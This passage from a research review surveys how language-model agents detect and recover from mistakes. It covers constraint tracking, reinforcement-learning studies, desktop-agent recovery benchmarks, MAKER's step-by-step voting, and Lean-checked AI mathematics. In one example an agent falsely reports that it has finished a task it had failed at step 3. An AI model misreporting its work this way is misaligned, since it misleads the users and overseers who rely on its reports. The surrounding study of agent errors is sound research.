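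After a rejection, Loci considers every option the user might really want and gives each one a probability. The suspicion score for a constraint is the total probability of the options that it rules out. Suppose the assistant has recorded "before 6 p.m.", "non-stop" and "under $300", and these are the flights the user might want:

| Possible flight | Probability | Constraints that rule it out |
|---|---|---|
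| Evening, non-stop, $280 | 0.6 | Before 6 p.m. |
| Afternoon, non-stop, $350 | 0.3 | Under $300 |
| Evening, one stop, $250 | 0.1 | Before 6 p.m.; non-stop |

The departure time scores 0.7, the price 0.3 and the non-stop rule 0.1. The scores can add up to more than 1 because the assistant may have made several mistakes. Loci drops a constraint with a very high score, asks the user about one with a moderate score and keeps the rest. This avoids restarting the conversation, which would lose good information, or continuing with a false constraint.

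In a controlled test with the highest rate of planted errors, Loci correctly ranked a wrong constraint first in 74.4% of failed conversations, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative. In free-form conversations on four subjects, Morosini and colleagues found that Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer extra turns than the strongest alternative to reach the right answer. The method needs a limited list of things the user might want, so it suits a flight search better than a request for help with an essay. The experiments also assumed that users answered its checks reliably.

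### How often agents recover

Agents have to notice many of their mistakes themselves, because there is no user to reject the result. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) measured how often they do by having Qwen3-8B attempt two sets of tasks, BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software tools correctly over several turns, and τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service test τ-bench. GPT-5.6 Terra then read every run, marked the wrong steps and judged whether the agent later corrected them.

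| | BFCL | τ²-bench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one error | 79% | 96% | 84% |
| Steps that were wrong | 16% | 29% | 19% |
| Wrong steps later corrected | 19% | 17% | 19% |
| Flawed runs with every error corrected | 18% | 3% | 14% |

These figures probably overstate how much the errors matter. On τ²-bench, only about 7% of runs were free of errors or fully repaired, yet the model scored about 34%, so many of the errors the judge counted must have been harmless.

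Li and Cai's training method, ReflectPO, uses the agent's own runs to create examples of recovering from mistakes. To find mistakes, it compares attempts at a task that begin the same way, then diverge and end with different results. It also looks for loops, in which the agent returns to an earlier situation. A stronger model then writes a hint about what went wrong. The software restores the environment to its state after the mistake, and the agent continues with the hint in view. The researchers remove the hint before training on the result, so the agent has to learn to recover without one.

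The method also gives each action its own reward. Suppose eight attempts share the same opening. Four then take one action and three of them succeed, while the other four take a different action and one succeeds. The success rate across all eight is 0.5, so the reward is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 for the first action and 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 for the second, before scaling. For the steps in a recovery, the reward is the new run's result minus the original's.

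On the two benchmarks together, Qwen3-8B scored 39.6 before training, 41.3 after ordinary reinforcement learning (Reinforce++) and 45.4 after ReflectPO. About half of ReflectPO's gain over Reinforce++ came from the more precise rewards, and the rest from the recovery examples. But the model trained with ReflectPO corrected only 2.5 percentage points more of the wrong steps than the one trained with Reinforce++, and fully repaired only 2.7 points more of the flawed runs. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the model making fewer mistakes.

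### What ordinary reinforcement learning improves

Li and Cai found that Reinforce++ reduced errors but hardly changed how often the agent recovered from them. Zhu, Jin and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B with a reward for finishing the task, then compared the trained and untrained models' next actions in identical situations.

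One test was FrozenLake, a simple game in which the model must cross a grid. In another, the model submits a program and can revise it after seeing the results of automatic tests. Over a mix of situations, the trained model chose the better action only 43% of the time in the game and 47% in programming. Just after a planted error, it did so 66% of the time in the game and 67% in programming.

The researchers also collected 191 points in BFCL runs where a tool call had just failed, about half from each model's runs. Each model then had one chance to continue from every point. The trained model fixed the call in 41.4% of cases and the untrained one in 27.2%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

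The two studies measure different things, which may explain why they disagree. Zhu and colleagues looked at the very next action, in many cases after a failed test or tool call had shown that something was wrong. Li and Cai used a judge to count every kind of error and check for a correction at any later point, so the agent often had to find the problem itself. The studies also used different training tasks and algorithms.

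Feedback may also explain why reinforcement learning improved recovery here, whereas in the SCoRe experiments it taught a model to repeat its first answer. An agent that has just seen a test fail does better by trying something else, but a model that only rereads its solution gets no new information that would favor changing it.

But a reward for eventual success doesn't penalise a careless first attempt. In the programming task, the quality of single actions fell during training while overall success rose. As a result, the trained model did worse than the untrained one when it had few turns. These figures show how often Qwen3-4B solved a programming problem in at least one of eight attempts:

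| Turns allowed | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Varied turn limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the maximum | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% |
| Half | 43.5% | 48.0% | 54.3% |
| The maximum (10) | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% |

The last column shows a simple remedy that Zhu and colleagues call BudgetMix. It keeps the same reward but varies the turn limit across training tasks, so the model sometimes has to succeed quickly. This matters most for agents that take actions that are hard to reverse, such as making payments.

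### Errors that produce no message

A failed tool call usually returns an error message, but many serious mistakes do not. In one of Li and Cai's examples, an agent converts a budget of 20,000 yuan to 2,857.14 dollars, then sets the dollar limit to 20,000. The software returns no error. The trained agent noticed and corrected the mistake in that run, but agents often continue without correcting such mistakes.

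*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how long such mistakes go unnoticed in agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse, keyboard and typed commands. In 619 failed runs by six agents, only 19% of the original mistakes were faulty actions such as wrong clicks. Another 57% were errors in planning or perception, such as when an agent misread a quantity and then ordered that amount. Most of the rest came from stopping at the wrong time.

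In the runs where the error eventually became visible, the first sign typically came 17 steps after the mistake. In 60% of these runs, it came at the final step. In one task, the agent, Kimi-K3, had to repeat a user's usual restaurant order. It failed to open the order history at step 3 but carried on. The error became clear only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished.

To test recovery, Hu and colleagues returned each agent to its own failed runs, between 0 and 25 steps after the mistake, without telling it that anything was wrong. They fixed any unrelated earlier mistakes and gave each agent three attempts:

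| Agent | Tasks completed from a clean start | Errors noticed | Tasks completed after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 85.0% | 16% to 32% | 19% to 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.9% | 19% to 44% | 0% to 8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 66.9% | 8% to 19% | 7% to 23% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.2% | 14% to 26% | 0% to 1% |

The ranges cover six starting points. An agent counts as completing a task if at least one of its three attempts succeeds.

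The gap between clean-start and recovery results is weaker evidence against the agents than it looks, because the recovery tasks are longer, combining several clean-start tasks, and each agent faced only tasks it had already failed. GPT 5.5 fails fewer tasks than the others, so its failures are probably on harder ones. Some samples also appear to be very small. Claude's best result, 7.7%, is what one success in 13 cases would give. The table is good evidence that agents often overlook their own mistakes, but it is not a reliable basis for ranking the agents.

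Agents also often noticed an error but left the affected files or records unchanged, or fixed only some of them. On average across the agents, 15.6% of attempts succeeded when the agent recognised a problem, compared with 12.2% when it did not. A developer who relies on an agent's own warnings would therefore still need to check what the agent did next.

### Training on recovered runs

Hu and colleagues then built 8,577 training examples, each starting from a real failure and ending in a successful recovery. For most of them, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B continued from the mistake with hints that became more specific if it kept failing. When it never succeeded, another model supplied the recovery. The researchers kept only the runs that a program confirmed as successful, removed the hints and trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to imitate the recoveries.

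The largest improvement was on tasks that began without an error. On MyPCBench, a set of 184 desktop tasks, the share that the model completed in at least one of three attempts rose from 9.2% to 24.5%. Training on a similar amount of text from successful runs raised it only to 13.8%. The training tasks were combinations of MyPCBench tasks, so familiarity could explain some of the gain, but both trained versions of the model had this advantage. On Odysseys, a set of web tasks from outside the training environment, the share rose from 24.1% to 34.9%.

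Recovery itself improved much less. These are the results when the model took over its own failed runs:

| Steps since the mistake | Errors noticed, before → after training | Tasks completed, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.8% → 41.5% | 1.2% → 4.7% |
| 10 | 23.9% → 38.6% | 0% → 2.7% |
| 20 | 14.3% → 30.8% | 0% → 0% |
| 25 | 15.6% → 29.0% | 0% → 0% |

The model noticed far more errors but still completed very few tasks, and none once 20 steps had passed. One difficulty is that the agents could see only their 20 latest screenshots, so they then had to infer the original mistake from its effects. The later steps may also have spread the error to several applications.

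When the trained model took over Kimi-K3's failed runs just after the mistake, it completed 16.6% of the tasks, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3 itself. The difference may partly reflect the choice of tasks, since Kimi-K3 had already failed all of them. At 20 steps, Kimi-K3 completed more, 23.1% compared with 15.2% for the trained model.

### New objectives and new kinds of practice

Several of these gains did not require a new training objective. BudgetMix kept the usual reward and changed the turn limits, and the computer-use study used ordinary imitation on a new kind of example. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the usual reward produced most of the gain once the model practised on conversations. Developers who expect scaling to solve the problem could reasonably cite these results as support, as long as the added training includes practice on tasks that have already gone wrong.

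Changing the training objective brought further improvements. The anchor reward and ReflectPO's separate rewards for each action both beat ordinary reinforcement learning by a few percentage points. The abstention reward targets a skill that models don't learn from rewards for correct answers alone. *Found in Conversation* reports the largest gains in conversations, but it doesn't compare its method directly with ordinary reinforcement learning, so it is uncertain how much of those gains required a new objective.

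None of these studies trained a frontier model. They trained models with 3 to 35 billion parameters and tested large commercial models such as GPT-4.1 and GPT 5.5 only as released. A frontier model can solve more problems when it has all the facts at once, so it would have more ability to regain in a conversation. But its developer may already train it on long tasks with realistic mistakes, in which case these methods would add less.

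## Splitting, voting and outside checking

Training can make a model better at detecting its mistakes, but developers can also build a system that removes the mistakes it makes. Cognizant, an IT services company, announced the best-known example in November 2025. Its system, MAKER, solved a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. The thinking models in Apple's puzzle experiments had begun to fail at seven or eight disks.

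### How MAKER works

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had the model make only one move per call. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the new position, and the software copies both into the next prompt. It leaves out all older replies, so the prompt never grows and old mistakes can't pile up in it. The error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks increased.

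For each move, MAKER queries the model several times and accepts an answer once it leads every other answer by k votes. If k is 3, three matching answers settle the move immediately. If one of the first three disagrees, the majority answer needs two more votes to lead four to one. Voting happens before the move is made, so a wrong proposal that is outvoted only adds extra calls.

MAKER also discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long replies were too rare to change the average error rate much. The main benefit was that there were fewer moves where the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, there would have been only one or two such moves in the whole puzzle, but there were many more when the researchers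 allowed long replies and tried to repair bad formatting.

### The mathematics of the vote

Suppose that each vote is independent, that the right answer has probability p and that there is only one wrong answer. The chance that the vote picks the wrong one is

P(step fails) = 1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

This is because every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead can be paired with one that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, by switching each vote. The first sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. This ratio is the same for every pair, so it is also the odds that the right answer wins.

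These are the results for a step accuracy of 99%:

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a step fails | Average votes per step | Chance of 1,048,575 perfect moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1.0 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 2.0 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 3.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.1 | 99% |

Raising k, the required lead in votes, from 3 to 4 takes a third more calls and makes a task that would probably fail almost certain to succeed. At this accuracy, each increase of one in k allows a task about 99 times longer, so the number of votes needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the task's length.

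MAKER used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended thinking, and a k of 3. If the model's error rate was 1 in 1,000, it would have made about 1,000 mistakes without voting, while voting with a k of 3 would give a 99.9% chance of a perfect run. OpenAI's thinking model o3-mini made fewer errors per move, but Meyerson and colleagues calculated that voting with gpt-4.1-mini would be much cheaper.

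Voting takes much more computation when each call makes many moves, because two replies match only if every move in them matches. For the same k, making m moves per call multiplies the computation by about 1/p^(m−1), where p is the step accuracy. At 99% accuracy, that is 2.7 times the computation for 100 moves per call, 150 times for 500 and 23,000 times for 1,000.

One perfect run can't confirm the predicted success rate, since a system with a 34% chance of success would also succeed sometimes. The pattern of votes is better evidence, because the number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the first three rounds, as the theory predicts.

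### What MAKER needs from a task

The researchers supplied the strategy, so the experiment tests only whether models can follow it, though models usually suggest the same one when asked. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) describes the achievement as "flawless execution of a known plan" and leaves planning as the next step. In early experiments on multiplying large numbers, the team had models propose and vote on ways to split the problem, with promising results.

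The steps must also be separable. In the Tower of Hanoi, each call needs only the positions of the 20 disks and the previous move. A programmer changing a large codebase may need to remember why an earlier decision ruled out the obvious approach, and a short summary might leave that out. MAKER also counted two votes as the same only if they matched exactly, which works for disk moves but not for paragraphs of advice.

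Shared errors are the most serious limit. The formula assumes that every step has the same accuracy, but for no apparent reason a few of MAKER's moves had much higher error rates than the rest, and one took 18 rounds to settle. If ten moves had an accuracy of 60%, voting with a k of 3 would get all ten right only about 7% of the time, however accurate the model was on the other million. Voting makes accuracy worse when it starts below 50%. With only two possible answers, the same k lowers it from 40% to 23%.

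Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models, so that the votes are less likely to share a mistake. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) finds that MAKER's structure fits its theory of reliable networks, but excludes general debate between models because a debater can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

### Why voting barely helped with the running sum

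In MAKER, each vote was on one short job with no history, so its success does not contradict the slight gain that Sinha and colleagues got from majority voting. In their running sum, each sample came from a model handling the whole task, with a long history of earlier turns or a long list of words to add. Samples from that prompt are all subject to the same difficulties.

Voting also helps much more when the model is already accurate. With k = 3, voting cuts an error rate of 0.1% to about one in a billion, a millionfold reduction. It cuts a 5% error rate to 0.015%, a roughly 340-fold reduction, but cuts a 40% error rate only to 23%. In MAKER, splitting the task kept accuracy high enough for voting to remove nearly all the remaining errors.

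Researchers could split the running sum in the same way. To test this explanation directly, they could show the model only the last total and the next word, and take a vote on every turn.

MAKER is strong evidence that, on tasks that split cleanly, a small model in a well-designed system can stay reliable for more steps than a much larger model working alone. The running-sum result, where a larger model helped more than voting did, is a better guide to tasks that don't split cleanly.

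### Checkers that recognise a right answer

Voting can succeed only if the right answer is the most common one, while a checker can find a right answer that is rare. If a model produces a valid proof in 5% of its attempts, a perfect checker has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one in 100 attempts. Pass@k is the relevant measure when such a checker is available.

Mathematicians have such a checker in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally check every result. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a system from the company Axiom in which a model translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and writes a proof, and a separate checker verifies it. For some open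 problems, the system has produced a complete proof in about 24 hours without help.

### 372 problems out of about 4,000

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so roughly 9% led to a published result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions for 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the problems tried.

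The release shows that a model can find very long correct arguments. One paper proves in 199 pages that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the spacing of prime numbers, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, and it comes with a Lean proof. That result took a special procedure, but Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the others came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI therefore did not have to pick each of those out of hundreds of separate attempts.

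The results also count against the simplest version of LeCun's argument, in which any wrong token ruins the answer. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between 1 and 20 million tokens. If LeCun's assumption held, a 50% chance of success over a million tokens would require an error rate below 1 in 1.4 million. More likely, the model took many wrong turns and abandoned or repaired them, though some of the tokens may have come from parallel attempts.

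This doesn't mean that the model succeeds every time. OpenAI could publish the 372 results and leave out the rest, but a company whose agent issues refunds has to deal with every outcome. The 9% success rate is little evidence for or against reliability, because a model can fail to solve an open problem without making a mistake. It would be more informative to know how the other 3,600 or so attempts ended, since a dependable model would admit that it had no proof rather than write a convincing false one.

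Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that in June 2026 the best model got six or seven of ten research-level problems right. This result measures the accuracy of an older model, and it can't show consistency because there were no repeated runs.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October, Leech's team had counted 14 more proofs that needed repairs, which is normal at the frontier of mathematics. Together these make up about 2% of the manuscripts. That is a low rate for such difficult work, but it is a minimum because people had had only four days to find mistakes.

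About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn papers did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). This is only weak evidence that Lean catches errors, because the three withdrawals came from a single mistake and more than half the papers had no Lean code anyway. OpenAI warns in its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues".

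### What a checked proof guarantees

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but someone still has to check that this is the intended statement. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of this version. A mistake that made the theorem easier would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

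Code can also cover less than its paper. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not said that it did. In one case, the paper proves a 1960 conjecture in full, but the code covers only one of its corollaries. Similarly, OpenAI's December papers disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Lean accepted the proof of that counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the papers also contain broader results, including that infinitely many such spaces exist.

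Confirming that the formal statement is the intended one is usually much easier than checking the whole proof, but it can still be a large job. Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI's skill at proving theorems but warn that a rushed effort to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage.

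### Work without a cheap checker

Few tasks have a checker as good as Lean. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, argues that the October results could be a real step towards general intelligence, or could come from clever use of Lean and artificial training data, with "no generality whatsoever". OpenAI disclosed too little about its methods to settle this. The results therefore can't show whether they came from a larger model, longer thinking or more reinforcement learning, or how well the same model would do on tasks where nothing can check its work.

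How much a checker leaves to the model depends on the work:

| Work | Available check | What the model must still get right |
|---|---|---|
| Following a known procedure | A program, or a vote on each step | The choice of procedure |
| Proving a theorem | Lean | Finding a proof and stating the theorem correctly |
| Writing software | Automatic tests | Anything the tests don't cover |
| Booking a trip | The airline's records | What the traveller wanted |
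| Planning a research project | Expert opinion, or results months later | Almost everything |

Handing a step to a program removes one source of error, but the model still has to choose the right program and give it the right input. Sinha and colleagues point out that calling tools correctly also requires reliable execution, and that much reasoning is too fuzzy to turn into a tool. If an agent misreads a quantity, as one did in the desktop experiments, the shop's software will run without error but process the wrong order.

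A developer can still have a second model or a person review such work, as long as the review comes before any irreversible action.
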